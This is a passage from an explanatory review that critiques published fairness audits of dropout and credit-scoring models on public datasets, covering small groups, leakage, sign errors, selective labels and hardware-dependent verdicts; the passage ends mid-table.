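Many auditors leave out groups below a minimum size. Sutariya and Petersen let users set the minimum, which they describe as a pragmatic way to limit the number of combinations. A minimum prevents headline results based on two or three people and reduces multiple testing. It can also protect privacy, since a table of four disabled dropouts may identify them.

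Herlihy and colleagues object that excluding or merging small groups can keep an audit from uncovering harm to the people it is meant to protect. Wastvedt and colleagues argue similarly, noting that marginalised groups are often small. Excluding small groups also gives a college an incentive to record few of its disabled students, because it then never has to report how its model treats them.

Weighting gaps by group size does not solve the problem. Ferrara and colleagues discuss a measure that multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. With the Portuguese figures, a 40-point gap for special-needs students would score 0.4 × 0.012, or 0.0048. A 5-point gap for debtors would score 0.05 × 0.114, or 0.0057, and would look more serious.

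The case for including small groups in an audit is stronger than the case for excluding them, provided the auditor doesn't treat a noisy rate as a finding. A minimum size can reasonably decide which groups get a significance test, but it should not decide which groups appear in the audit. The minimum should apply to the number of people used to calculate each rate. A group of 100 students with five dropouts is large enough for a rough flag rate but not for a useful true positive rate, which is calculated from the dropouts alone.

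For the smallest groups, the auditor can give counts and an interval where privacy allows, and call the result inconclusive. The college can also examine individual cases. If the model missed one of four students with special needs who dropped out, a staff member allowed to see the records can check whether it handled a reduced course load or an approved absence incorrectly. A single case can reveal a faulty column that the college should correct before the next cohort arrives, though it can't show how often the model makes that mistake.

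## Audits on public student datasets

Researchers have trained many models on the Portuguese dropout data and on OULAD, then compared the predictions across groups. Anyone can download both datasets and repeat the work, so mistakes in these audits are easier to find than in audits of private records. Several researchers have also used the same columns, so readers can compare their results.

### Debtors, gender and special needs in one test set

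The most informative results for debtors come from *Fairness in Predictive Analytics* (Μούσια, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Macedonia in Thessaloniki. Μούσια removed the 794 students still enrolled and tested an XGBoost model on 1,089 of the remaining 3,630. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. The model predicted 987 of the 1,089 outcomes correctly, or 91%.

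The thesis reports no group counts or uncertainty, but the four gaps it gives for each column are enough to recover the counts. For debtor status, the shares of the two groups predicted to graduate differ by 0.4667 and have a ratio of 2.9835, so they must be about 70.2% and 23.5%. The model predicted that 701 of the 1,089 students would graduate, so the group with the lower share, the debtors, must have 136 members. The two error-rate gaps then determine how many debtors dropped out and how many of them the model flagged. The same steps work for gender and special needs.

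| | Debtors | Non-debtors | Men | Women | Special needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 136 | 953 | 365 | 724 | 8 |
| Dropped out | 110 | 322 | 199 | 233 | 2 |
| Flag rate | 76% | 30% | 53% | 27% | 25% |
| True positive rate | 88% | 81% | 88% | 79% | 2 of 2 |
| False positive rate | 27% | 3% | 10% | 3% | 0 of 6 |
| Precision | 93% | 92% | 92% | 93% | 2 of 2 |

The debtor columns show the conflict between precision and false positive rates in real data. Precision is about the same for debtors and non-debtors, but debtors who graduate are nearly eight times as likely to be flagged as non-debtors who graduate. The odds of dropping out are about eight times as high for debtors, which accounts for almost all of the difference in false positive rates. Only 26 debtors in the test set graduated, so their false positive rate of 27% has a Wilson interval from 14% to 46%, though even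 the lower end is far above the rate for non-debtors.

Μούσια draws the opposite conclusion, that the model treats debtors more favourably, because of a sign error. The thesis defines its gaps as the disadvantaged group's rate minus the other group's, but the published numbers fit only if the subtraction went the other way. Checking the direction against the confusion matrix would have revealed the error.

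The gender result matters more for a college that wants to help students at risk of dropping out. The model missed 21% of the women who dropped out and 12% of the men, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from about 3 to 17. The corresponding gap between debtors and non-debtors is 7 points, and its interval just includes zero.

The audit includes only eight students with special needs, and the model classified all of them correctly. The thesis reports an 11-point gap in predicted graduation for this group, to four decimal places. The model identified both of the group's dropouts, but with only two cases, the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 34% to 100%, so the audit provides almost no information about students with special needs.

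Leakage may also have inflated the accuracy. The model's most influential column was the number of second-semester courses passed, and a student who left during the first year has passed few or none. Debts recorded after students left would also inflate the 88% true positive rate for debtors.

One of the thesis's attempts to correct the model shows why an audit needs more than one metric. Learning Fair Representation, which re-encodes each row so that group membership is hard to recover from it, cut the flag-rate gap between debtors and non-debtors from 47 points to 6. An auditor who checked only this gap, which measures demographic parity, would have recommended the corrected model. But the corrected model missed 59 of the 110 debtors who dropped out, compared with 13 for the original.

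### The FAIREDU results

In *FAIREDU*, Pham, Do and colleagues (2024) audited debtor status and gender on the Portuguese data, and gender and disability on OULAD. They mainly wanted to test a method for reducing gaps, but they also report the gaps in ordinary models. They trained on a random 85% of rows, tested on the other 15%, repeated this 100 times and averaged the results. The table shows the results for their logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted columns and converts the total into a probability.

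| Dataset and column | Group sizes in the full data | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap among people with the favourable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, debtor | 503 and 3,922 | 29 points | 13 points |
| Portuguese, gender | 1,557 men, 2,868 women | 41 points | 19 points |
| OULAD, disability | 3,164 and 29,429 | 30 points | 32 points |
| OULAD, gender | 17,875 men, 14,718 women | 10 points | 12 points |

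The paper gives no confidence intervals. Averaging over 100 splits reduces the effect of any one split, but every split draws on the same 503 debtors, so the average can still be wrong about debtors in general. Each test set would contain only about 75 debtors. Logistic regression also produced larger gaps overall than decision trees or random forests, so the size of the gaps depends partly on the choice of algorithm.

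The Portuguese figures are hard to accept because they imply different overall rates of favourable predictions for the same model on the same dataset. Pham and colleagues report both the difference and the ratio between groups, so the method used on the thesis gives approximate rates here too. Their gender figures imply that about 43% of all students received a favourable prediction, while their debtor figures imply 32% or 38%, depending on which group had the higher rate. Averaging over splits seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

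The OULAD figures pass the same check, since both columns imply that the model predicted success for about 39% of students. It predicted success for 11% of disabled students and 42% of others. This very large gap probably reflects a weak model more than a large difference between the students. The model had 12 columns and an accuracy of only 59%. When a model has little information, most of its probabilities are near the threshold of 0.5, and a modest penalty for disability can push a whole group below it.

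The mitigation result supports this reading. The original model predicted failure for nearly every disabled student and was 58.8% accurate. After the researchers dropped the gender and disability columns and removed the other columns' linear correlation with them, the disability gap fell from 30 points to 2, while accuracy fell only to 58.2%.

### What happens to students who are still enrolled

The Portuguese data have three outcomes, but most fairness measures need two. Researchers have handled the 794 still-enrolled students in different ways, so what a flag means varies between studies.

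Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) compared several options in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*. They trained random forests with ten-fold cross-validation on all 4,424 students. They audited gender, international status and their combination, but not debtor status or special needs. Their results are averages over the ten folds, without intervals. The table adds the thesis's model for comparison.

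| Treatment of the 794 students | What a flag predicts | Base rate | Gender gap in flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them with graduates | Leaving | 32% | 19 points |
| Count them with dropouts | Not graduating on time | 50% | 23 points |
| Remove them | Leaving, among students with a settled outcome | 39% | 26 points |

The first two rows are directly comparable, because only the outcome changed. The third also reflects a different algorithm and test set.

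Counting students who are still enrolled as non-dropouts suits a college that wants to prevent withdrawals, since a student who takes an extra year has not left. Counting them as dropouts suits a college concerned with delay, but the group would then include people who later finish. Removing them is the hardest to justify. A college making predictions doesn't know who will still be enrolled at the end, so it would have to score these students too, and an audit without them leaves those scores unchecked. Removing them also makes the model look better, because outcomes are harder to predict for students with slow or mixed progress.

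Pham and colleagues do not say which option they chose. Their logistic regression had an accuracy of 84.3% and found 88.5% of positive cases, close to the 84.7% and 88.1% for the random forest that Grazioso and colleagues trained to separate graduates from everyone else. Grazioso and colleagues' model for dropouts found only 71%. FAIREDU therefore probably counted still-enrolled students with the dropouts, which would mean that its debtor gap and the thesis's describe different outcomes.

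Grazioso and colleagues argue that researchers should keep all three outcomes and use measures designed for them, because merging them into two usually understates unfairness. Merging does lose information. A dropout who was predicted to graduate will get no help, while one who was predicted to need an extra year might get some, and a two-outcome audit can count those errors as the same.

The paper's three-way version of demographic parity takes the largest gap among the three predicted outcomes. For gender, the gaps are 19 points for dropout, 4 for still enrolled and 23 for graduation, so the three-way score is 23. The paper reports that auditing "still enrolled" alone understates the disparity by 19 points, the difference between 23 and 4. That figure means less than it seems to, because a maximum can never be smaller than the numbers it came from, and the 4-point gap is a correct answer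 to a narrower question. Printing all three gaps would be more useful to readers than choosing one.

Taking the maximum is a bigger problem when groups are small. International men make up 0.68% of the data, which is about 30 people, or three per fold. The three-way error-rate gap for the combined groups was 0.61, and it rose to 0.90 after the researchers added synthetic students to the training data. With three people spread over three outcomes, a group's rate in one fold will often be 0% or 100%. Chance would produce gaps about that large, so they are poor evidence of how the model treats international men.

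### Predicting who passes an Open University module

In *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025) used more informative OULAD data than FAIREDU did, including average assessment scores and total clicks on course pages. Their logistic regression reached 75% accuracy, and XGBoost performed about the same. They used ten-fold cross-validation on 25,690 records, of which about 2,500 belonged to disabled students and 11,604 to women. They grouped students who withdrew with those who failed.

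The logistic regression had a lower true positive rate for disabled students than for others, and a higher one for women than for men. Opoku and colleagues chart these gaps with 95% intervals across the folds but do not give the numbers. Like other intervals from cross-validation, these may be too narrow.

They treat passing as the positive outcome, so their result means that the model wrongly flagged disabled students who went on to pass more often than other students who passed. They chose this metric because they wanted at-risk students to be "equally identified across groups", but checking that requires comparing how often the model flagged students in each group who failed or withdrew. They also compute a second measure that averages the gaps for both outcomes, but an average cannot show whether the model overlooks struggling disabled students in particular.

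The study also leaves out about 6,900 of OULAD's 32,593 records, which could matter. Every student it includes had at least one assessment and one click, so the missing records probably include many students who signed up but never started, the ones an early-warning system would most need to find. The clicks and scores also appear to cover the whole module, which would be another case of leakage, since a student who withdraws in week five stops clicking.

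### A simulated nudge

da Silva, Eicher and Longo (2026), in *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data*, avoid some of that problem by predicting withdrawal week by week. Their model estimates a hazard, the probability that a student who is still enrolled will withdraw in a given week, using only activity up to that point. They trained it on 22,815 enrolments and tested it on 9,778, including 2,216 withdrawals.

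They then simulated a rule that gave students two weeks of support after a week without online activity, and they lowered each supported student's hazard during those two weeks. The rule changed the retention gaps between men and women and between disabled and other students by about 0.05 percentage points each. The direction of these changes stayed the same across 500 bootstrap resamples.

This result does not show that the model is fair. The study measures how a hypothetical intervention changes a gap, and that change could be near zero even if the model had unequal error rates. The change also follows largely from arithmetic. Suppose one group has a weekly hazard of 2% and another 3%. After ten weeks, 81.7% and 73.7% remain. Halving the hazard for two weeks raises these to 83.4% and 76.0%, and the gap shrinks from 8.0 points to 7.3 because halving the hazard removes more risk from the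 second group.

da Silva and colleagues are clear that they estimate no real effect and offer the gap measure as a monitoring tool. The bootstrap shows how much the calculation would vary with a different set of enrolments. It cannot show whether disabled students would respond to a nudge as other students do, which is what a college would need to know. The researchers also resampled the 32,593 enrolments instead of the 28,785 people behind them.

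### Models that read a sequence of answers

*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) has the most careful statistics of the OULAD audits, but it covers a different kind of model, knowledge tracing, which predicts how a student will do on the next task from the results of earlier ones. A knowledge-tracing model receives a sequence of results for each student rather than a single row of data. For example, it might receive a high score on the first assessment and a low one on the second, and it updates its estimate after each. Tutoring software uses these predictions to decide what a student should practise next.

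The researchers trained four such models on data from 70% of 19,822 students, used 10% to decide when to stop training and tested on the remaining 20%. The models predicted whether a student would score at least 70 on the next assessment. The 3,965 test students supplied 29,183 predictions, only about seven each. For every comparison, the researchers reported a bootstrap interval and a permutation p-value, both calculated with the student as the unit. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction across 44 tests on OULAD and a second dataset.

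All four models ranked women's results slightly less accurately than men's. The AUC was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower for women, and ABROCA ranged from 0.015 to 0.019. Three of the four gender results remained significant after the correction, though sometimes only two did when the models were retrained from different random starting points. The practical difference looks small, since at a threshold of 0.5 the larger of the two error-rate gaps was between 0.8 and 1.7 points.

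The gender finding also depends on what counts as a good score.

| Score required | ABROCA for gender | Significant before correction |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (official pass mark) | 0.032 to 0.039 | In all four models |
| 60 | 0.007 to 0.014 | In none |
| 70 | 0.015 to 0.019 | In all four models |

The researchers chose a score of 70 because about 96% of submissions reach the pass mark, which leaves too few low scores to compare. The reason is sensible, and they published the other results. An auditor who tried only a score of 60 would have reported no gender gap.

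None of the four models had a significant gap for disability. The comparison involved 327 disabled students and 3,638 others, and the paper does not state the size of the gap. By a rough calculation, the minimum detectable difference in AUC was between about 2 points, if all 2,412 predictions for disabled students were independent, and about 6 points, if each student's results were so alike that they carried no more information than a single one. A disability gap as large as the gender gap would therefore usually have been missed, even before the correction for 44 tests.

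The results should also be read with caution because the audit leaves out students who withdrew before submitting any work and so have no sequence to predict. These include some of the disabled students whom the university served worst. ABROCA compares only how well a model ranks results within each group, so a model could underestimate every disabled student's results by the same amount and still get a perfect score.

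A mitigation experiment in the same paper shows how insensitive the test is. The researchers trained each model against a second model that predicted the student's gender from the first model's internal state. In one case, this cut the gender ABROCA from 0.019 to 0.004 but made the model's predictions much worse, lowering its AUC from 0.839 to 0.711. The fall in ABROCA was not statistically significant (p = 0.20), even with about 2,000 students of each gender. An audit that cannot confirm a change of that size with so many students has little chance of detecting a modest gap for 327 disabled students.

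The second dataset, Eedi, contains 15.9 million answers to school mathematics questions. The same four models had almost no gender gap there, with an ABROCA of at most 0.004, but they were consistently less accurate for pupils from poorer families. On OULAD, none of them had a significant gap by neighbourhood deprivation when the required score was set at 70. A vendor could not fairly cite either result as evidence about its software on another platform.

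### Training with and without the sensitive column

In 2021, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec found that adding protected attributes to their dropout model made little difference. Later results suggest that the effect depends on which other data the model uses.

The knowledge-tracing models ranked women's results less accurately than men's, even though gender was never an input. The gap may come from differences in which modules men and women take, or in how predictable their scores are.

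When Opoku and colleagues left the neighbourhood deprivation column out of OULAD, the rates for more and less deprived students moved closer together. For gender, age and disability, their best results came from a different method, which adjusts the other columns so that their distributions match across groups. This fits the idea that the other columns carry some of the same information as gender, age and disability. However, the researchers chose the best of several methods after seeing the results, which favours methods that did well by chance.

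FAIREDU goes further than removal. For each remaining column *x*, Pham and colleagues fit a regression on the sensitive columns and keep only what it fails to explain:

new *x* = *x* − (β₀ + β₁ × gender + β₂ × debtor)

After this step, the adjusted columns have the same average for debtors and non-debtors. On the Portuguese data, the method cut the gender gap in favourable predictions from 41 points to 11, but the debtor gap only from 29 to 24. Accuracy fell from 84.3% to 81.9%. An earlier method that adjusts for one sensitive column at a time cut the debtor gap to 7 points. Adjusting for the sensitive columns jointly should remove linear correlation with debtor status just as thoroughly, so the weaker result is puzzling and adds to the doubts about the paper's Portuguese figures.

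These experiments support testing a column on the college's own data before deciding whether to include it. The column will often make little difference in a model with grades and activity records, but it may largely determine the predictions for a whole group in a model with few columns, like the 12-column one on OULAD. None of these studies trained otherwise identical models on the Portuguese data with and without the debtor and fee columns, which would be the most useful comparison given the doubts about when the college recorded them.

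### Comparing results for the same column

| Data and column | Study | Finding | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, debtor | Μούσια | Debtors flagged 47 points more often | None |
| | Pham and colleagues | 29-point gap | None |
| Portuguese, gender | Μούσια | Men flagged 26 points more often | None |
| | Grazioso and colleagues | 19- or 23-point gap, depending on the outcome | None |
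| | Pham and colleagues | 41-point gap | None |
| OULAD, gender | Pham and colleagues | Women predicted to succeed 10 points more often | None |
| | Opoku and colleagues | Women who pass wrongly flagged less often | Intervals across folds |
| | *Accuracy Is Not Enough* | Women's results ranked slightly less accurately | Bootstrap and permutation tests |
| OULAD, disability | Pham and colleagues | Disabled students predicted to succeed 30 points less often | None |
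| | Opoku and colleagues | Disabled students who pass wrongly flagged more often | Intervals across folds |
| | *Accuracy Is Not Enough* | No significant gap in ranking | Permutation tests |

On the Portuguese data, both studies find large gaps, but the thesis reports a much larger gap for debtor status than for gender, while FAIREDU reports a larger one for gender. The thesis is more believable here, although it misreads the sign, because its published gaps can be reproduced exactly from whole numbers of students. Its ordering also matches the actual dropout rates in its test set, which differ by 47 percentage points between debtors and non-debtors and by 22 between men and women.

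The seemingly contradictory OULAD results for gender can all be true, because a model can predict success more often for women than for men, wrongly flag fewer of the women who pass, and still be slightly worse at telling which women will do well. For disability, both studies of pass-or-fail models found a disadvantage for disabled students. The null result came from a different kind of model that predicted a different outcome, and the test had little statistical power. On balance, the evidence suggests that ordinary models trained on OULAD flag disabled students too readily. The published figures do not show how often those models miss disabled students who need help.

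Studies like these work well for testing how a method behaves on fixed data. They can show that an algorithm produces a large gap between groups when it uses a particular column, that a correction moves the harm elsewhere, or that a finding disappears when the researcher redefines the outcome. A college can use these results to choose a method before applying it to its own students.

Audits on public datasets cannot show how any college treats its students. The researchers chose the algorithms, thresholds and columns, and no adviser acted on the predictions. The Polytechnic Institute of Portalegre supplied the records behind the debtor results, but the model was trained in Thessaloniki, so its results are not evidence that Portalegre overlooked anyone. A real system may use different columns, flag a fixed share of students and leave the final choice to staff, and any of these differences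 could widen or close the gaps in the table.

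## Audits on public credit datasets

Public credit datasets have most of the weaknesses of public student datasets, and they also lack outcomes for applicants whom lenders refused.

### The datasets and their sensitive columns

Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, tested a credit model on eight public datasets. In all eight, they treated age as the sensitive attribute and compared borrowers aged 25 or under with older borrowers.

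| Dataset | Rows | Default rate | Share aged 25 or under | Default rate, older | Default rate, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South German | 1,000 | 30.0% | 19.0% | 27.2% | 42.1% |
| Thomas | 1,225 | 26.4% | 7.7% | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| MyHome | 7,000 | 40.0% | 7.0% | 39.7% | 44.3% |
| Taiwan | 30,000 | 22.1% | 12.9% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| UK | 30,000 | 4.0% | 19.8% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| PAKDD | 50,000 | 26.1% | 11.5% | 25.0% | 34.3% |
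| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6.7% | 2.0% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Vehicle loans | 233,154 | 21.7% | 22.8% | 21.0% | 24.0% |

Younger borrowers default more often in every dataset, so the fairness metrics conflict in all of them. On the Thomas data, a model with equal precision and true positive rates for both age groups would have a false positive rate about three times as high for younger borrowers as for older ones.

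The number of rows is a poor guide to how small a difference an audit can detect. Give Me Some Credit has 150,000 rows, but a 20% test set contains only about 68 young defaulters. If the model identifies 75% of defaulters, the minimum detectable difference in true positive rates is about 15 percentage points, hardly better than for debtors in the much smaller Portuguese student data. The minimum is about 35 points for the South German data and 3 points for the vehicle loans.

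Studies of the same dataset often audit different columns. On the Taiwanese data, Hurlin and colleagues compare women with men. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) lists sex, education and marital status as the protected attributes. In *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) use the data but audit none of its groups because they consider the columns coarse and specific to Taiwan. A claim that a model is fair "on the Taiwan data" therefore means little unless the reader knows which column the study audited.

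Outcome labels need the same check. Giang and colleagues define bad credit as the positive class in the PAKDD data and give the ratio of positive to negative cases as 2.83 to 1, which would mean that 74% of the customers had bad credit. The default rate in *FINDR* is 26%, so the ratio is almost certainly reversed.

### The German gender column

The German credit dataset is the smallest of the eight and among the oldest in use. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) dates the loans to 1973–1975 and lists sex and age as the protected attributes.

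The data combine sex and marital status in a single column. The original documentation lists separate codes for single, married and divorced men, one code for single women, and one for married or divorced women. Hurlin and colleagues grouped these codes by sex and counted 310 women and 690 men.

The original documentation was wrong. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping published a corrected version, which is the South German dataset in the table. In the corrected coding, one value covers both single men and women who are or have been married. Researchers had been counting the 310 people with this value as women, but their sex can't be determined from the column. Another 92 people, previously counted as married or widowed men, are single women.

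Any gender gap computed from these data is therefore a gap between two groups that each include both men and women. People coded as women defaulted more often than those coded as men (35% against 28%), but men and women may not actually differ this way. Audits by age don't have this problem.

The corrected documentation also shows that bad loans were deliberately and heavily oversampled. This doesn't distort true and false positive rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it does distort precision. A model that catches 70% of defaulters and wrongly flags 20% of good borrowers has a precision of 60% when 30% of loans go bad. If the real rate were 5%, its precision would be 16%.

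### Testing a credit score and tracing a gap to a column

The lasting contribution of Hurlin and colleagues is their use of a chi-squared test instead of a rule of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. The faulty gender column doesn't make this method less valid. For demographic parity, the auditor counts the people in each combination of group and prediction, calculates the count expected if group and prediction were unrelated, and adds up (observed − expected)²/expected over the four combinations.

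For example, the overall default rate in the recorded outcomes is 30%, so the expected numbers of defaulters are 93 among the 310 and 207 among the 690. The actual numbers were 109 and 191. The four terms add up to 5.7, which is above the 5% limit of 3.84, so the difference is significant (p = 0.017). A model that predicted every outcome correctly would produce the same counts and fail the test. For error-rate parity, the auditor does the same calculation separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid, then adds the two results.

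Hurlin and colleagues trained six kinds of model on the German data, with and without the gender column. Most combinations of model and fairness definition failed when the column was included, which was to be expected in part because they kept only models that used gender. Most combinations passed when the column was left out. The exception was a neural network, which still failed demographic parity with a p-value of about 0.01.

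These models were tested on the same 1,000 rows they were trained on, so that the tests would include enough people. This is a serious weakness because a model that memorised every row would make no errors, so its error-rate gaps would be zero for any group.

Small changes in a model's settings also changed whether it passed. One decision tree passed, but another, trained with slightly different limits on its depth and branch size, failed almost every test. Its AUC was 0.84, against 0.89 for the first. A further 891 combinations of settings produced 33 trees that performed about as well and failed demographic parity. These 33 are hard to interpret, because they are under 4% of the total and a test at the 5% significance level would wrongly fail about that many fair models.

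To find the source of a gap, they give every applicant the same value in one column, rerun the finished model and repeat the test. If any value raises the p-value above 0.05, the column is a "candidate variable". The second tree had six: loan duration, credit history, loan purpose, savings, account status and telephone. The first five were related to default, gender or both, while telephone was only weakly related to either. When they recorded everyone as having no telephone, the p-value rose from 0.02 to 0.52 and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833.

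Deleting a column and retraining the model worked less well than fixing the column's value. The tree still failed demographic parity when retrained without credit history, purpose or savings, presumably because it relied on other columns instead. Removing account status lowered its AUC to 0.67. Fixing a value also suits lenders, whose validation teams usually cannot change the finished model.

The procedure searches many columns and values for one that passes, using the same rows each time, so some passes will be luck. A fix can also pass by making the model useless. At one value of account status, the tree approved everybody, so approvals were unrelated to gender. An auditor should confirm a fix on new data and check how many people the model still flags.

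The Taiwanese data allowed a better test, with 17,408 cardholders for training and 8,575 for testing. Three results were significant: XGBoost and the neural network failed demographic parity, and XGBoost also failed equal opportunity. If the researchers ran all six models against all six definitions, as they did on the German data, chance alone would produce about two failures in 36 tests. They argue that low power cannot explain the other results because the dataset has 30,000 rows. That is right for flag rates, but the share of defaulters caught is measured on only about 1,900 people in the test set, so the minimum detectable difference is roughly 6 percentage points.

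### Audits without a threshold

Lenders change their thresholds, so some researchers compare the predicted probabilities directly. Medina-Olivares and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one group's scores would have to change to match the other group's. If every young borrower who repaid scored 0.05 higher than the older repayer at the same rank, the distance among repayers would be 0.05. Their error-rate version adds the distance among repayers to the distance among defaulters.

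They then trained models with a penalty on this distance, and the effect on predictive performance varied greatly. On the Taiwanese data, the distance between age groups started at about 0.08, and a strong penalty brought it close to zero. But even at half that penalty, the AUC of their own model had fallen from 0.774 to 0.665. On the vehicle loans it fell from 0.641 to 0.513, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Several of these datasets predict default poorly even without a penalty (the PAKDD models have AUCs below 0.59), so a small gap may only mean that the model barely distinguishes borrowers who default from those who repay, whatever their group.

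*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* compares the size of a model's errors between two groups. If the model gives an applicant a 20% probability of being denied a loan and the lender denies the loan, the error is 0.8. The method ranks all applicants by error, plots each group's running total of errors along the ranking, and measures the distance between the two curves. It converts this distance into a score between 0 and 1, where 1 means no disparity. A separate permutation test accounts for the groups' unequal sizes.

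A simulation in the paper shows that the score can mislead when used alone. The researchers simulated 5,000 people, 10% of them in a minority group, and added random noise to the minority's predictions. This should have lowered the fairness score, but the score rose from 0.59 to 0.72 for logistic regression and also rose for the other three models. Each time, the permutation test correctly found no significant difference before the noise was added and a significant one afterward.

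The same researchers applied the method to 446,902 mortgage applications made in New York State in 2017, comparing two racial groups. All four models failed the permutation test with p = 0.0005, the smallest value that 2,000 permutations can produce.

That result is weaker evidence of unfairness than it appears, because errors depend on base rates. Suppose a model gives someone the correct probability *p*. The error is 1 − *p* with probability *p*, and *p* otherwise, so on average it is

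*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The denial rates reported for the full sample and for a version with equal-sized groups imply that lenders denied about 17% of majority applicants and 31% of minority applicants. If every applicant had their group's average risk of denial, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of 0.28 for majority applicants and 0.43 for minority applicants, so it would fail the test.

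Removing the loan-purpose column probably increased the disparity, although the paper reports that it improves fairness in all four models. The score rises, but the test statistic, which measures the disparity after allowing for group size, gets worse in all four models, going from 79 to 137 for logistic regression. Only 9% of these applicants belong to the minority group, and in the simulation the score indicated the wrong direction of change in such a case.

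### Who gets a decision the lender can explain

The hybrid model of Kanziga and colleagues starts with an ordinary logistic scorecard and adds a correction from boosted trees. For each person they calculate how much of the prediction came from the scorecard:

interpretable share = scorecard probability / (scorecard probability + size of the correction)

Below 70%, they call the prediction "ML-driven". The lender would then find it harder to tell a refused applicant why.

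The hybrid model ranked borrowers in the Taiwanese data as well as XGBoost, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.775. The fairness audit used a different dataset, a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, and the outcome was whether each person had a bank account. Rural respondents fell into the ML-driven class 18 percentage points more often than urban ones. The gap was 32 points between people with at most primary schooling and those with more, and 22 points between Ugandans and Kenyans. Men and women showed almost no gap.

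These gaps may partly be an artefact of the formula. Suppose two people's predictions both get a correction of 0.05. If the scorecard gives one person a probability of 0.60, the interpretable share is 0.60/0.65, or 92%. If it gives the other 0.10, the share is 0.10/0.15, or 67%, and that prediction counts as ML-driven. Groups in which fewer people have accounts will therefore tend to have more ML-driven predictions, even if the trees adjust everyone equally. If the model predicted *not* having an account instead, the second person's share would be 0.90/0.95, or 95%. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio depends on which outcome counts as positive, and they mention a version on the log-odds scale as future work. Until someone tries it, the education gap in particular is hard to interpret.

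They also say that having a bank account is not the same as repaying a loan. They use it as a stand-in for the earlier decision of whether a lender would consider the person at all. But a rural respondent may lack an account because there is no branch nearby.

### The applicants a lender turned away

Hurlin and colleagues call the missing outcomes of refused applicants a problem of "selective labels". The effect on an audit can be large. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 700 applicants who would repay, but the lender has refused more of them in group B. A new model trained on similar information flags many of the same people.

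| Applicants who would repay | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted in the past | 650 | 500 |
| Of these, flagged by the new model | 50 | 40 |
| Refused in the past | 50 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged by the new model | 20 | 100 |
| False positive rate, accepted only | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| False positive rate, all who would repay | 10% | 20% |

An auditor with the lender's repayment records would see only accepted applicants and report almost equal false positive rates, but among all applicants, good borrowers in group B are twice as likely to be flagged. Auditing only accepted applicants can also overstate a gap, depending on whom the lender refused.

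Reject inference is the general name for methods that estimate how refused applicants would have behaved. One common method gives more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the refused ones. If the lender accepted a quarter of the applicants with a certain income and credit history, each of those it accepted counts as four people. Another method uses a model fitted to accepted applicants to fill in outcomes for the rest. Both usually assume that

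P(default | *x*, accepted) = P(default | *x*, refused)

where *x* stands for the recorded columns. In words, among people with identical records, the lender's decision says nothing more about who would default.

Weighting assumes that accepted and refused applicants with the same records would default at the same rate. This assumption fails when the lender used information missing from the dataset. Suppose a loan officer interviews applicants with identical records and refuses the half who seem unsure of keeping their jobs. If 10% of the accepted half default and 30% of the refused half would have, the default rate for all applicants would be 20%, but weighting would estimate it at 10%. If the officer refused applicants out of prejudice instead, the refused applicants were no riskier than the accepted ones, and a correction that assumed they were would build the prejudice into the audit.

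Weighting can't help where the lender accepted nobody, such as below a minimum credit score, because there are no similar borrowers to give more weight to. Any estimate for those applicants extrapolates beyond the data. If missing outcomes are filled in by the model under audit, or by one much like it, the audit compares the model with itself and will find few errors.

Repayment data on accepted borrowers cannot show whether the assumption holds. A lender can test it by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, though this costs money and may leave some of them in debt. An auditor without such a sample can report the lowest and highest possible default rates. If a lender accepted 500 of 1,000 applicants and 50 of those accepted defaulted, the default rate among all applicants lies between 5% and 55%. That range is too wide to settle much, but the records alone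 cannot narrow it.

Public credit datasets do not show whether refused applicants would have repaid. The German data cover loans that a bank granted, and the Taiwanese data cover people who already held credit cards. American mortgage disclosures include refused applicants, but they record the lender's decision rather than repayment. A model trained on these disclosures learns to predict lenders' decisions. Its "false positives" are applicants it predicted would be refused but who were accepted, whether or not they could afford the loan.

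### Rerunning the same model on different hardware

Audits of the same model on the same test set can give different results because the way computers round numbers depends on the processor, the software and the number format. A score of 0.4999 on one machine may be 0.5001 on another, which changes the decision if the threshold is 0.5.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how audits were affected when they changed only how the computer ran the models. They kept the models, records, thresholds and audit code fixed. They used four public tasks: predicting income and employment from California census records, mortgage approval in California, and hospital readmission among patients with diabetes. Only the mortgage task used credit data, and about 90% of its test applications were approved. They tested logistic regression, a small neural network, boosted trees and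 a language model that read each record as text, and later added a larger language model.

The audit included a group only if it had at least 100 test records. Error-rate comparisons also required at least 30 people in the group with the outcome and 30 without it. These rules would exclude young borrowers from an audit using a 20% test set of the South German data, because the set would contain only about 38 of them.

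Differences in arithmetic alone changed a few decisions but no verdicts under the planned tests. Reduced-precision set-ups, which lenders and others use to save time and memory, changed more. These set-ups also round the model's stored numbers or use different software, so the changes are not due to arithmetic alone.

Zhang and Chu counted a gap of at most 0.05 as a pass. They then compared verdicts by whether the gap's confidence interval contained 0.05.

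| Confidence interval for the gap | Verdicts | Changed by a reduced-precision set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Contained 0.05 | 17 | 6 |
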